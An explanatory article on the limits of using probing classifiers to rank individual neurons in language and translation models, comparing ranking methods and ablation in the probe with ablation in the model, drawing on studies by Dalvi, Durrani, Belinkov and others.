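# Limits of using probing-task correlations to find the neurons that matter for a model's main task

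## Neurons, probes and ablation

A neural network that processes language turns each word into a long list of numbers and computes its output from those lists. To learn what the individual numbers do, researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers alone. The simplest probes give a weight to each position in the list, called a "neuron". Researchers can then rank the neurons by weight, and papers have often described the top-ranked ones as important.

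A ranking of this kind identifies the neurons that help predict a label, which readers easily mistake for the neurons the model needs. The network was trained to translate or to guess missing words, not to predict the label, and it might do its own task perfectly well without the neurons that a part-of-speech classifier relies on. Only experiments can settle whether it does, and most of the founding ones date from 2018 to 2022.

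### One sentence, two tasks

*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) annotates the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" word by word. A network that translates English into German should turn it into something like "Obama empfängt Netanyahu in der Hauptstadt der USA". Translation is this network's main task, the one its developers trained it to do. The training data are pairs of sentences in the two languages, with no grammatical labels.

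In the translation networks of the early studies, an encoder reads the English sentence and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, and a decoder writes the German sentence from those vectors. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation for that word. A neuron therefore has one activation at "Obama", another at "receives", and so on. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) uses $z_{ij}$ for the activation of neuron $j$ at word $i$. The encoders in that study had two layers, each of which read the sentence in both directions with 500 neurons per direction. That makes 2,000 neurons, and 16,000 activations for the eight-word sentence about Obama and Netanyahu.

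The word "neuron" can also mean a unit inside a feed-forward layer, the part of a modern network that transforms each word's vector separately. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), it means a row or column of the network's parameter matrices, which does not change with the input. Results about one kind of neuron may not hold for another.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) set out the probing procedure that later work on translation models followed in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* They train a translation network, freeze the encoder's parameters, run sentences through it and record the vector for each word. They then train a separate classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. The correct label for "receives" is VBZ, a third person singular present-tense verb, and for "capital"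 it is NN, a singular noun. Predicting these labels is an auxiliary task, because the researcher chose it and the translation network never had to perform it.

The 2017 classifier had a hidden layer of its own, which makes it hard to say how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Dalvi and colleagues used a linear probe instead, because its weights can serve directly as a measure of each neuron's contribution. Such a probe computes the probability of label $l$ for word $i$ as

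$$P(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

where $z_i$ is the word's vector and $\theta_l$ is a list of weights for that label, one weight per neuron. If neuron 7 has a large weight for VBZ, positive or negative, a change in its activation moves the probe's prediction about VBZ a good deal. Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the ranking method that Dalvi and colleagues introduced, sorts neurons by the size of these weights.

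The same vector of 2,000 activations at "receives" feeds two separate computations. The decoder uses it, together with the vectors of the other words, to write a German sentence, and the probe uses it to produce the label VBZ. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing, because a researcher trains the original model once and then uses it only to supply vectors, so the model's own task plays no part in the analysis.

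### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish encoded information, which a probe can read from the activations, from used information, which changes the model's output when altered. For a ranking of neurons tied to an attribute such as tense, they apply a stricter test, requiring that modifying the top neurons change only the model's prediction with respect to that attribute.

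The example sentence shows how a probe can read information from a vector even when the decoder does not use it. Suppose the activations at "receives" reveal that the verb is singular. The decoder needs this information to produce "empfängt" rather than the plural "empfangen", and it may well get it from the vector at "receives". It may instead get it from the vector at "Obama", a singular subject, and use nothing from the verb. The probe's accuracy is the same either way, because its only input is the recorded vectors, which do not show how the decoder chose the ending.

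By 2026 few specialists would dispute that a model can represent information without using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. They consider it inappropriate to claim from probing that "the model uses $P$", where $P$ is the property the probe predicts, and they recommend probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats the difference between available information and causal use as well established. How much of the available information models use is much less settled, especially for individual neurons.

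### What people wanted from neuron rankings

Antverg and Belinkov give three reasons for finding the neurons that hold a piece of information. The first is to understand the model scientifically, including whether the information is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. The second is to control the output. For example, Dalvi and colleagues have in mind a translator that reliably picks the right German form of address, "Sie" or "du", and they also hope to reduce bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes like gender or race. The third is to make the network smaller, since engineers can prune most of the neurons if they turn out to be dispensable.

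These purposes do not all need the same ranking. Ranking neurons by the information they encode is enough for finding where part of speech is readable. Control requires neurons that change the output in the intended way when altered. Pruning requires neurons that the network can lose without translating worse. A part-of-speech ranking is a risky guide to those, because a neuron at the bottom may carry information unrelated to part of speech that translation depends on.

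Antverg and Belinkov treat a ranking of $d$ neurons as a permutation of the numbers 1 to $d$. A ranking is ideal for an auxiliary task $F$ if, for every $k$, the first $k$ neurons contain more information about $F$ than any other set of $k$ neurons. Finding even one such set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time as $d$ grows. In BERT, a 2018 language model whose layers each output 768 neurons per word, there are 768! possible orderings (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 768). Practical ranking methods are therefore approximations, but even an ideal ranking would be ideal only for $F$, because the definition does not include the main task.

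### Probing among the other methods

Probing is one of several ways to study neurons. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, sort the methods into five families and compare them on several attributes. One, which they label "causation", is whether the interpretation is connected to the model's own predictions.

| Family | What the researcher does | Connected with the model's prediction? |
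|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Looks at a neuron's activations over many sentences and works out its role by eye | No |
| Corpus-based | Matches a neuron's activations against the presence of a concept in a body of text | No |
| Probing-based | Trains a classifier on labelled activations and ranks neurons with its help | No |
| Causation-based | Changes neurons and watches the output, or attributes a prediction to particular neurons | Yes |
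| Miscellaneous | Among other things, clusters similar neurons or searches for neurons that behave alike in separately trained networks | No |

The last row includes cross-model correlation, which needs no labels. It scores a neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network that has learned the same main task. Dalvi and colleagues invented it to find the neurons that matter to the main task, assuming that several networks will each develop whatever the task requires. The survey still marks it "no" for causation, which is reasonable because measuring a correlation between two networks doesn't involve intervening on either of them.

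In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues list several limits of probing. A probe can memorise which label goes with which word, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the activations. Probing also needs labelled data, which restricts the analysis to concepts already defined and annotated, although a network may organise language in ways that grammarians have not named. For linear probes, the spread of activation values is also a problem because it differs greatly between layers, and they recommend rescaling the values before training the probe.

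The survey's most consequential remark, made as it turns to causation-based methods, is that the methods covered so far, including probing, "do not inherently reflect" neurons' "importance towards the model's performance". It also lists as an open issue that most studies leave causal relations out of both the method and its evaluation. All three of the survey's authors had also worked on Linguistic Correlation Analysis, so the criticism comes from within the field.

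Much of the field has since moved from studying single neurons to studying directions that run across many neurons. Barez and colleagues attribute this shift to polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. The older practice continues, however. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for key neurons for verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs in Meta's language model Llama 3 and ablates them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) analyses groups of neurons that have passed causal tests.

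### Ablation in the probe and ablation in the model

To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the neuron's average. Ablation can be used to check a ranking of neurons, because if the ranking is right, removing the top neurons should do more damage than removing the bottom ones. Dalvi and colleagues ablate neurons in two different places and measure damage to something different in each, so "important" has a different meaning in each case.

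Ablation in the probe is applied to the recorded activations. The researcher takes the 2,000 activations saved for "receives", keeps those of the 200 top-ranked neurons, sets the other 1,800 to zero, and runs the trained probe on the result. The researcher then does the same with the 200 bottom-ranked neurons. If the probe predicts VBZ and the other labels much better from the top neurons than from the bottom ones, the ranking works for the auxiliary task. A variant trains a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. Neither method changes the translation network's parameters or activations, so the network would still produce the same German sentence.

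In ablation in the model, the researcher overwrites the chosen neurons at every word as the encoder processes the sentence, and the decoder translates into German from the altered vectors. The translation gets worse if those neurons held information that the decoder uses and cannot get elsewhere. This doesn't require the probe, although it may have been used to choose the neurons.

Setting a neuron to zero is crude when zero is an unusual value for it, which is one reason to use the average. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which applies the technique to feed-forward units in the last such layer of a language model, gives the formula for a single unit $i$:

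$$\tilde{x}^{(i)} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

Here $x$ is the representation before the intervention, $n_i$ is the unit's current activation, $\bar{n}_i$ is its average over a reference set of inputs, and $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the vector through which the unit contributes to the representation. The formula replaces the unit's current contribution with its average contribution. The rest of the network then runs on $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, and the researcher measures how much the model's prediction error grows.

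Measuring the damage from ablation requires a score for the main task. Translation is usually scored with BLEU, which rates a translation by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in human reference translations; higher is better. Language models are scored with perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

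Only ablation in the model can change either score, because ablation in the probe doesn't affect the part of the network that produces the output. Dalvi and colleagues checked the rankings from Linguistic Correlation Analysis mainly by ablation in the probe, and those from cross-model correlation by ablation in the model. In one exception, they took neurons that a probe had ranked highly for part of speech and removed them from a running translation model.

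## How a probe ranks neurons and how the ranking is checked

Linguistic Correlation Analysis uses one trained probe to rank all of the probe's input neurons. Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 random sentences from the translation models' training data and tested them on 4,000 sentences from official test sets. The part-of-speech labels came from automatic taggers, so a probe's accuracy is the share of words for which its label matches the tagger's.

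### From activations to a ranking

The linear probe, a logistic regression, learns its weights from the activations recorded at every word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label of word $i$ and $z_i$ is its vector. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by $\lambda_1$, and the third is the sum of their squares, multiplied by $\lambda_2$. Statisticians call this pair of penalties the elastic net.

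The $\lambda_1$ penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every unit of weight. If a neuron improves the predictions by less than that amount, training sets its weight to exactly zero, which shortens the list of neurons. The $\lambda_2$ penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is lower for several small weights than for one large one. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation and their weights must add up to 2, the sum of absolute values is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. The sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads the weight across both neurons. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected the network to store some properties in single neurons and others in groups.

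The ranking depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging, found that accuracy hardly changed for values below $10^{-4}$, and used $10^{-5}$ for both penalties in all their experiments. But if many settings give almost the same accuracy, accuracy is little help in deciding which of their rankings to trust.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found this manual choice cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it with a score:

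$$S = \frac{(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})}{2}$$

The first bracket is the gap between the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20% of neurons and its accuracy when it keeps only the bottom 20%. The second is the accuracy lost by training with the penalties being tried instead of with none. The search favours penalties that widen the gap without losing much accuracy. The paper then uses this gap as evidence that the ranking is correct. It measures the gap on separate test data, but some gap is to be expected after a search that favours a large one.

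A trained probe ranks neurons for a single label by the absolute value of their weights for that label. The ranking ignores the sign because a strongly negative activation can be as informative as a strongly positive one. For example, Dalvi and colleagues show a neuron whose activation is strongly positive at "Supports", a present-tense verb, and strongly negative at "misappropriated", a past-tense verb.

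A tag set has many labels, and each has its own sorted list. To merge them, the algorithm uses each label's weight mass, the sum of the absolute weights for that label. It starts with a small percentage of this mass, takes for each label the top neurons that together hold that percentage, and puts them at the head of the ranking. It then raises the percentage step by step and appends whatever neurons are new. Take four neurons and two labels with these absolute weights:

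| Label | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBZ (third person singular present verb) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NN (singular noun) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each row adds up to 10. At 1% of the mass, A alone is enough for VBZ and D alone is enough for NN, so A and D rank first. Above 50%, D is no longer enough for NN, so C comes next. Above 60%, A is no longer enough for VBZ, so B comes last.

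In this scheme, a label whose weight is concentrated in a few neurons should contribute few of them, but Antverg and Belinkov observed that the algorithm took the same number from every label. They point out that if one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five neurons from each label, which puts three unimportant neurons above five important ones. They replaced the merging step with the neuron's average absolute weight over all labels, which worked better in their early experiments. Two rankings attributed to the method can therefore differ in order, even if they use the same trained probe. The NeuroX software library, which includes the method, offers a separate ranking for each label as well as one for the whole set.

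### Two other rankings

Antverg and Belinkov compared Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which they call LINEAR, with two alternatives. The first, GAUSSIAN, comes from work by Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell in 2020. It also trains a probe, but one that models how the activations are distributed for each label. The model assumes that the vectors of all words with label $l$ follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$. For any set of neurons $S$, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

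$$P(l \mid z_S) = \frac{P(l)\,\mathcal{N}(z_S;\, \mu_{l,S}, \Sigma_{l,S})}{\sum_{l'} P(l')\,\mathcal{N}(z_S;\, \mu_{l',S}, \Sigma_{l',S})}$$

The subscript $S$ means that only the entries for those neurons are kept. A Gaussian distribution over 768 neurons already contains the distribution over any subset of them, so the probe can be evaluated on a new subset without further training. The ranking starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the neuron that helps the probe most:

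$$S \leftarrow S \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{j \notin S}\ \text{performance}(S \cup \{j\}) \Big\}$$

A linear probe has no such shortcut. The same greedy search would need a freshly trained probe for every candidate at every step, or 295,296 probes for 768 neurons. (Antverg and Belinkov give the number as $d!$, which is the number of possible orderings. A greedy search needs far fewer, though still too many to be practical.)

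Antverg and Belinkov introduced the second alternative, PROBELESS, which involves no classifier. It takes the average vector $q(l)$ of all words with each label and scores neuron $j$ by the differences between those averages:

$$r_j = \sum_{l,\,l'} \lvert q_j(l) - q_j(l') \rvert$$

If a neuron averages 0.8 on present-tense verbs and −0.4 on past-tense verbs, the difference is 1.2. Calculating this difference for every neuron and sorting the results gives the ranking.

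The three methods partly agree. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from each method in a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per layer. Three random selections of 100 would have 1.69 neurons in common on average, and the three methods' selections always had more. LINEAR and PROBELESS usually had the largest overlap. PROBELESS was also the most consistent across languages. Its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, while two random selections would have 13 on average. GAUSSIAN was rarely as consistent.

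### Weights are not correlations

The name Linguistic Correlation Analysis suggests that a neuron with a large weight is correlated with the label. It need not be. Let $y$ be the label, coded as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let $n$ be noise that has nothing to do with it. One neuron carries both and a second carries only the noise:

$$h_1 = y + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The probe $h_1 - h_2$ recovers the label exactly because the noise cancels. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two neurons tie for first place. Yet $h_2$ has zero correlation with the label and is useless for predicting it alone. The probe uses $h_2$ only to remove the noise from $h_1$. PROBELESS would give $h_2$ a score of zero because the noise has the same average for singular and plural words.

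A probe can also rank informative neurons too low. If ten neurons are identical and track the label perfectly, the $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads the weight evenly over them. Each then has a tenth of the weight that a single such neuron would need, and may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies.

A probe's weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one neuron's activation is multiplied by 10 and all the weights the network applies to it are divided by 10, the network's output is unchanged, because every later computation gets the same input. A linear probe without penalties can then make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on that neuron, which moves the neuron down the probe's ranking, while its PROBELESS score becomes ten times as large and moves it up the PROBELESS ranking. With penalties on the weights, the effect is harder to predict, because using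 the neuron now incurs a smaller penalty.

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling all activations to the same spread before training. This removes the second problem but not the one with $h_1$ and $h_2$, which can arise at any scale. A weight measures what a neuron adds to one particular probe, given the other neurons in the probe's input.

### Masking and retraining

Researchers usually check a ranking by ablation in the probe. Dalvi and colleagues used both forms of it: masking, which keeps the trained probe and hides the other neurons from it, and retraining, which fits a new probe to the selected neurons. These are the accuracies for English part of speech in the translation model, where the probe reaches 93.5% with all neurons:

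| Neurons kept | Masking: top | Masking: bottom | Retraining: top | Retraining: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

Masking confirms that the ranking reflects how the probe works, but it is much weaker evidence of where the network holds information on part of speech. The bottom neurons rank low because the same probe gave them small weights. Unless their activations are unusually large, a probe left with only these neurons computes almost the same score for every label and can hardly tell words apart.

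Retraining is the more informative check, and it shrinks the gap between the top and bottom 10% of neurons from 54 points to 8.5. A new probe trained on only the 200 neurons that the first probe used least still labels four in five words correctly. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the network, with a larger share in the top neurons. The skew is stronger in their language models. Averaged over all the properties they tested, the gap after retraining is 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 in the translation models. They suspect that translation models distribute information more, but note that the difference may arise because their language models read text in only one direction, while their translation encoders read it in both.

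Neither check in that study included randomly chosen neurons. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues added them in 2020, using probes that read all the layers of a language model at once (9,984 neurons in BERT). For part-of-speech tagging, accuracy was 90.2% when they masked all but the top 20% of neurons, 28.5% when they kept a random 20%, and 16.9% when they kept the bottom 20%. The ranking mattered much less for supertagging, which labels each word's syntactic role in detail. Accuracy was 75.1% with the top neurons and 71.1% with random ones. The researchers attribute this to information about complex properties being spread so widely that many different subsets contain enough of it.

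Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that would give nearly the same accuracy as using all of them. They added neurons from the top of the ranking, 1% at a time, and retrained the probe until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, about 400 of the 9,984 neurons were enough, with 95.9% accuracy compared to 96.0% for the full set. The same number was enough in XLNet, another language model of the same size. Supertagging needed about 1,500 neurons.

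A minimal set of part-of-speech neurons is one small set that suffices, and the procedure does not guarantee that it is the only one. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) repeated the search with a slightly looser threshold and then retrained probes on the same number of neurons chosen by PROBELESS. For part of speech in BERT, the top 5% of neurons reached 95.9% under their own ranking and 95.5% under PROBELESS. The difference was larger for chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases (95.0% against 90.4%). The paper concludes that many subsets carrying the same information coexist in a network.

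### How much comes from recognising the word

A probe can predict part of speech quite well just by identifying the word, because most words nearly always have the same tag. Dalvi and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a baseline that uses no neural network. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall.

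| Labels | Commonest-tag baseline | Probe on translation model | Probe on language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |

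For English part of speech in the translation model, the probe's accuracy is 1.9 points higher than a lookup table's, and the evidence for grammatical information beyond the word itself rests on that small margin. A probe retrained on the top 20% of neurons reaches 91.2%, just below the lookup table. Most of the probe's accuracy could come from neurons that help tell one word from another, and those neurons would then receive large weights in a ranking meant to find neurons that encode grammar. The margin doesn't prove this, since a probe may use both word identity and context, but the ranking can't separate the two.

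Dalvi and colleagues name French part of speech in the language model as the only case where a probe fails to beat the baseline, but their figures show a second. For French morphology in the translation model, the probe scores 88.0% and the baseline 89.5%. They checked accuracy to make sure that the weights were meaningful enough to rank neurons by, and this probe fails that check. The translation-model probes for German part of speech and English semantic tags beat the baseline by 4.3 and 5.9 points.

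Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct test in 2019. They assign each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "capital" might always be a 7 and "the" always a 3. These labels have no connection with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which number. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real labels}} - A_{\text{random labels}}$$

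A low value means that the probe can memorise, so its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar.

For BERT and part of speech, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues report a selectivity of 14.5 points with all 9,984 neurons. Accuracy on the real labels was 96.0%, so the probe must have got about 82% of the random labels right. With the top 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.7 points at almost the same accuracy, which shows that the smaller probe relies less on memorisation. They take the rise as a sign that the selection works well, but a probe on any 400 neurons has less room to memorise than one on all 9,984, so the rise is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

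### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

All these checks use a probe's accuracy to evaluate a ranking, and the probe is usually the same kind that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov call this the first pitfall of the method, because the accuracy depends on both the ranking and how good the probe is as a classifier. Suppose LINEAR reaches 80% with its own top 50 neurons and GAUSSIAN reaches 85% with its own. GAUSSIAN's neurons may be better, or GAUSSIAN may be a better classifier that would score higher with almost any neurons.

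To separate the two, they gave both the linear and the Gaussian probe the same seven rankings: the three original rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one. They tested up to 150 neurons at a time in 156 configurations, each combining one of nine languages, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers of multilingual BERT. To reduce the risk of memorisation, they dropped labels that occurred with fewer than 100 different words.

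The results fell into three patterns. In almost half the configurations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random one, which in turn beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe was used, as one would hope. In a second group, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In the third group, the linear probe with random or reversed neurons beat the Gaussian probe with its supposedly ideal ones.

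Antverg and Belinkov attribute both surprising results to the probes. Given enough neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity than the Gaussian probe in every configuration, which suggests that the Gaussian probe gets part of its accuracy from memorising words. Most of the part-of-speech configurations are in the second group, and memorising helps most with part of speech because pronouns, determiners and other function words are few and keep their labels. In the third group, few or none of the informative neurons had activations that followed a bell curve, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly. Its accuracy could fall as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

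A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe for each. When Antverg and Belinkov did that, the linear probe performed better on small sets of neurons chosen by GAUSSIAN's ranking, but better on larger sets chosen by its own. They suggest that GAUSSIAN's ranking falls behind because its greedy search considers every option for the first neuron but a shrinking fraction of the possible sets after that, and because it tends to pass over informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian. PROBELESS gave decent results but usually did worse than the other two.

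All three methods tend to put neurons that are informative about the attribute first. With either probe, neurons from the top of a ranking were significantly better than random ones, and random ones better than those from the bottom. But the experiment gives reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of its ranking's quality. It also doesn't examine the model's own predictions, which are the subject of the second pitfall.

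### Two criteria applied to the same activations

The choice of criterion still matters in recent work. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for BERT neurons that distinguish text written by a language model from text written by people. For each of six text generators, they took 7,500 passages, half of them human, and recorded the vector that each of BERT's 12 layers produces at a special marker at the start of the passage. Together, the 12 vectors contain 9,216 neurons, which they rescaled to the same spread before training any probe. A linear probe on all 9,216 neurons correctly identified the source of 90.5% to 98.8% of passages, depending on the generator.

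Blicharz and Grunwald selected neurons in two ways. They used a probe with a strong $\lambda_1$-type penalty and kept only the neurons with nonzero weights. They also tested each neuron alone by its AUC, the probability that a random machine-written passage has a higher activation than a random human one. A useless neuron scores 0.5, and they kept neurons above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a significance test. They compared the two selections with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from their averages.

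| Text generator | Chosen by the probe | Chosen one by one | Jaccard index | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 15 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 43 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 38 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 17 |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the two criteria select largely non-overlapping neurons. This is clearly true for GPT-2, where the sets are the same size and share about 15 neurons out of 85. It is misleading for GPT-4, where the index is low mainly because one set is more than six times as large as the other. About 64 of the probe's 74 neurons also pass the test on their own, so the probe mostly selected a few representatives from a large pool of informative neurons, as one would expect from a penalty that does not favor keeping near-copies.

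The study is also relevant to the example of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Blicharz and Grunwald took the neurons that the probe chose most consistently and compared the vector of their probe weights with the vector of differences between their average values on machine-written and human passages, which PROBELESS sorts by. The cosine similarity was between 0.057 and 0.138, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. A neuron's weight in these probes was therefore a poor guide to how much its average differed between the two kinds of text.

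The selection was more stable with more data. With 7,500 passages, the sets of neurons chosen in different training runs had an average Jaccard index between 0.67 and 0.76. In a preliminary comparison with 1,000 passages and the same penalty, the probe kept fewer than ten neurons and the index was between 0.14 and 0.50. Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and sample size partly because they gave stable selections, so the higher figures are achievable but a typical study would not get them.

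They then tested the selected neurons by intervention. Copying the neurons' activations from a machine-written passage into a human-written one changed the probe's classification in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, at least about ten times as often as copying the activations of the same number of random neurons. They describe this as evidence of a causal role, but that role is in the probe's decision. They altered stored vectors after BERT had finished running, so the test did not involve BERT's own predictions.

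The selected neurons were dispensable even for the probe. A new probe trained only on the 45 to 62 most consistently chosen neurons was right in 86.5% to 97.2% of cases. But when Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages, the full probe lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six generators, and 1.06 for Cohere. The thousands of remaining neurons held enough of the same information to compensate.

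## What happened when probe-ranked neurons were removed from translation models

Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from a trained English-French translation model in the order a probe had ranked them, and compared the damage with that caused by removing neurons using a ranking made without labels.

### The models and the ranking without labels

The encoder and decoder were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. An attention mechanism let the decoder use the vectors of all the source words. The English and French training data were two million sentences from United Nations documents, and the German-English data came from a competition in translating spoken language. Dalvi and colleagues split the data for each language pair into three equal parts and trained a separate model on each, with the same settings but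 different starting weights.

Cross-model correlation uses these sets of three models. It scores neuron $j$ of model $m$ by its best match in any other model:

$$\text{score}(x_j^m) = \max_{m' \neq m,\ j'} \rho\big(x_j^m,\, x_{j'}^{m'}\big)$$

Here $x_j^m$ is the neuron's activations over all the words of an evaluation text, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If a neuron's best matches in the second and third models correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.6, the neuron's score is 0.9.

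A weakness of this formula, as printed, is that it counts only positive correlations. An LSTM neuron can carry the same information with its sign reversed, as long as the weights that read it are reversed too, and which sign it has after training is a matter of chance. If a neuron has one counterpart in each of the other two models, both will have the opposite sign about a quarter of the time, and the formula will miss them. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by the same group, uses the absolute value of the correlation instead. This matters in practice, since one of the study's English-Arabic models has a neuron that tracks verb tense, and its best match in an English-French model correlates with it at −0.69.

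A neuron may score highly even if the decoder doesn't use it. The scores are computed by running all the models on the same text, so two neurons' activations may correlate simply because both reflect the same simple property of the input. The evidence that the ranking reflects importance for translation comes from ablation.

There is fairly strong evidence that the top-ranked neurons matter more for translation than the bottom-ranked ones. Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero in the running translation models, starting once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. Removing the top 50 of the 2,000 neurons (2.5%) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and translation papers often report improvements of a single point, so a loss of 15 to 20 is severe. In the language models, perplexity also rose much more when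 the top neurons were removed first.

Dalvi and colleagues tested whether the cross-model ranking just picks neurons whose activations vary a lot, since zeroing those changes the vectors most. They ranked the German-English model's neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. Each of these rankings shared less than 10% of its top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and removing neurons in those orders did less damage. Agreement between models therefore captured something that these single-model statistics did not.

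### Removing neurons in part-of-speech order

The comparison on the English-French model involved four orders of removal. Two came from probes, one trained on part of speech and one on semantic tags, which label words by meaning (as a location or an event, for example). The other two were the cross-model ranking from the top down and from the bottom up. Dalvi and colleagues show the results as curves and describe how they compare:

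| Order in which neurons were removed | Damage to translation |
|---|---|
| Cross-model ranking, top first | Greatest |
| Semantic-tag ranking, top first | Less |
| Part-of-speech ranking, top first | Slightly less than with semantic tags |
| Cross-model ranking, bottom first | Least |

They had expected removing the top neurons in the probe rankings to do less damage than removing those in the cross-model ranking because, they write, probe rankings "may not result in the most salient neurons for the actual task", which here is translation. A conference poster by Dalvi and colleagues gives much the same reason for having a second method: the first may not find all the neurons that matter to the model itself.

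The result shows that neurons near the top of a part-of-speech ranking have some relevance to translation. Zeroing them lowers BLEU more than zeroing neurons from the bottom of the cross-model ranking, so the decoder was using some information from them. But this is a very weak comparison, because the bottom 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking are almost dispensable, and zeroing almost any other 50 might lower BLEU more.

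The comparison lacks a curve for neurons removed in random order. A random 50 out of 2,000 would include 1.25 of the top 50 cross-model neurons on average, along with neurons from throughout the rest of the ranking. The random curve would probably fall between the top-first and bottom-first curves, as the two probe curves do. The results therefore don't show whether a probe ranking is a mediocre guide to what translation needs or no guide at all. The comparison also leaves out the bottom of the part-of-speech ranking, so it doesn't show whether a neuron's place in that ranking matters for translation. Durrani and colleagues compared top, random and bottom neurons in 2020, but they removed them from the probe.

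Dalvi and colleagues conclude that translation is slightly more sensitive to neurons focused on semantic tags than to those focused on part of speech. This difference is even harder to interpret because it is small and comes from one model and one language pair. It would need to be repeated on several models before anyone relied on it.

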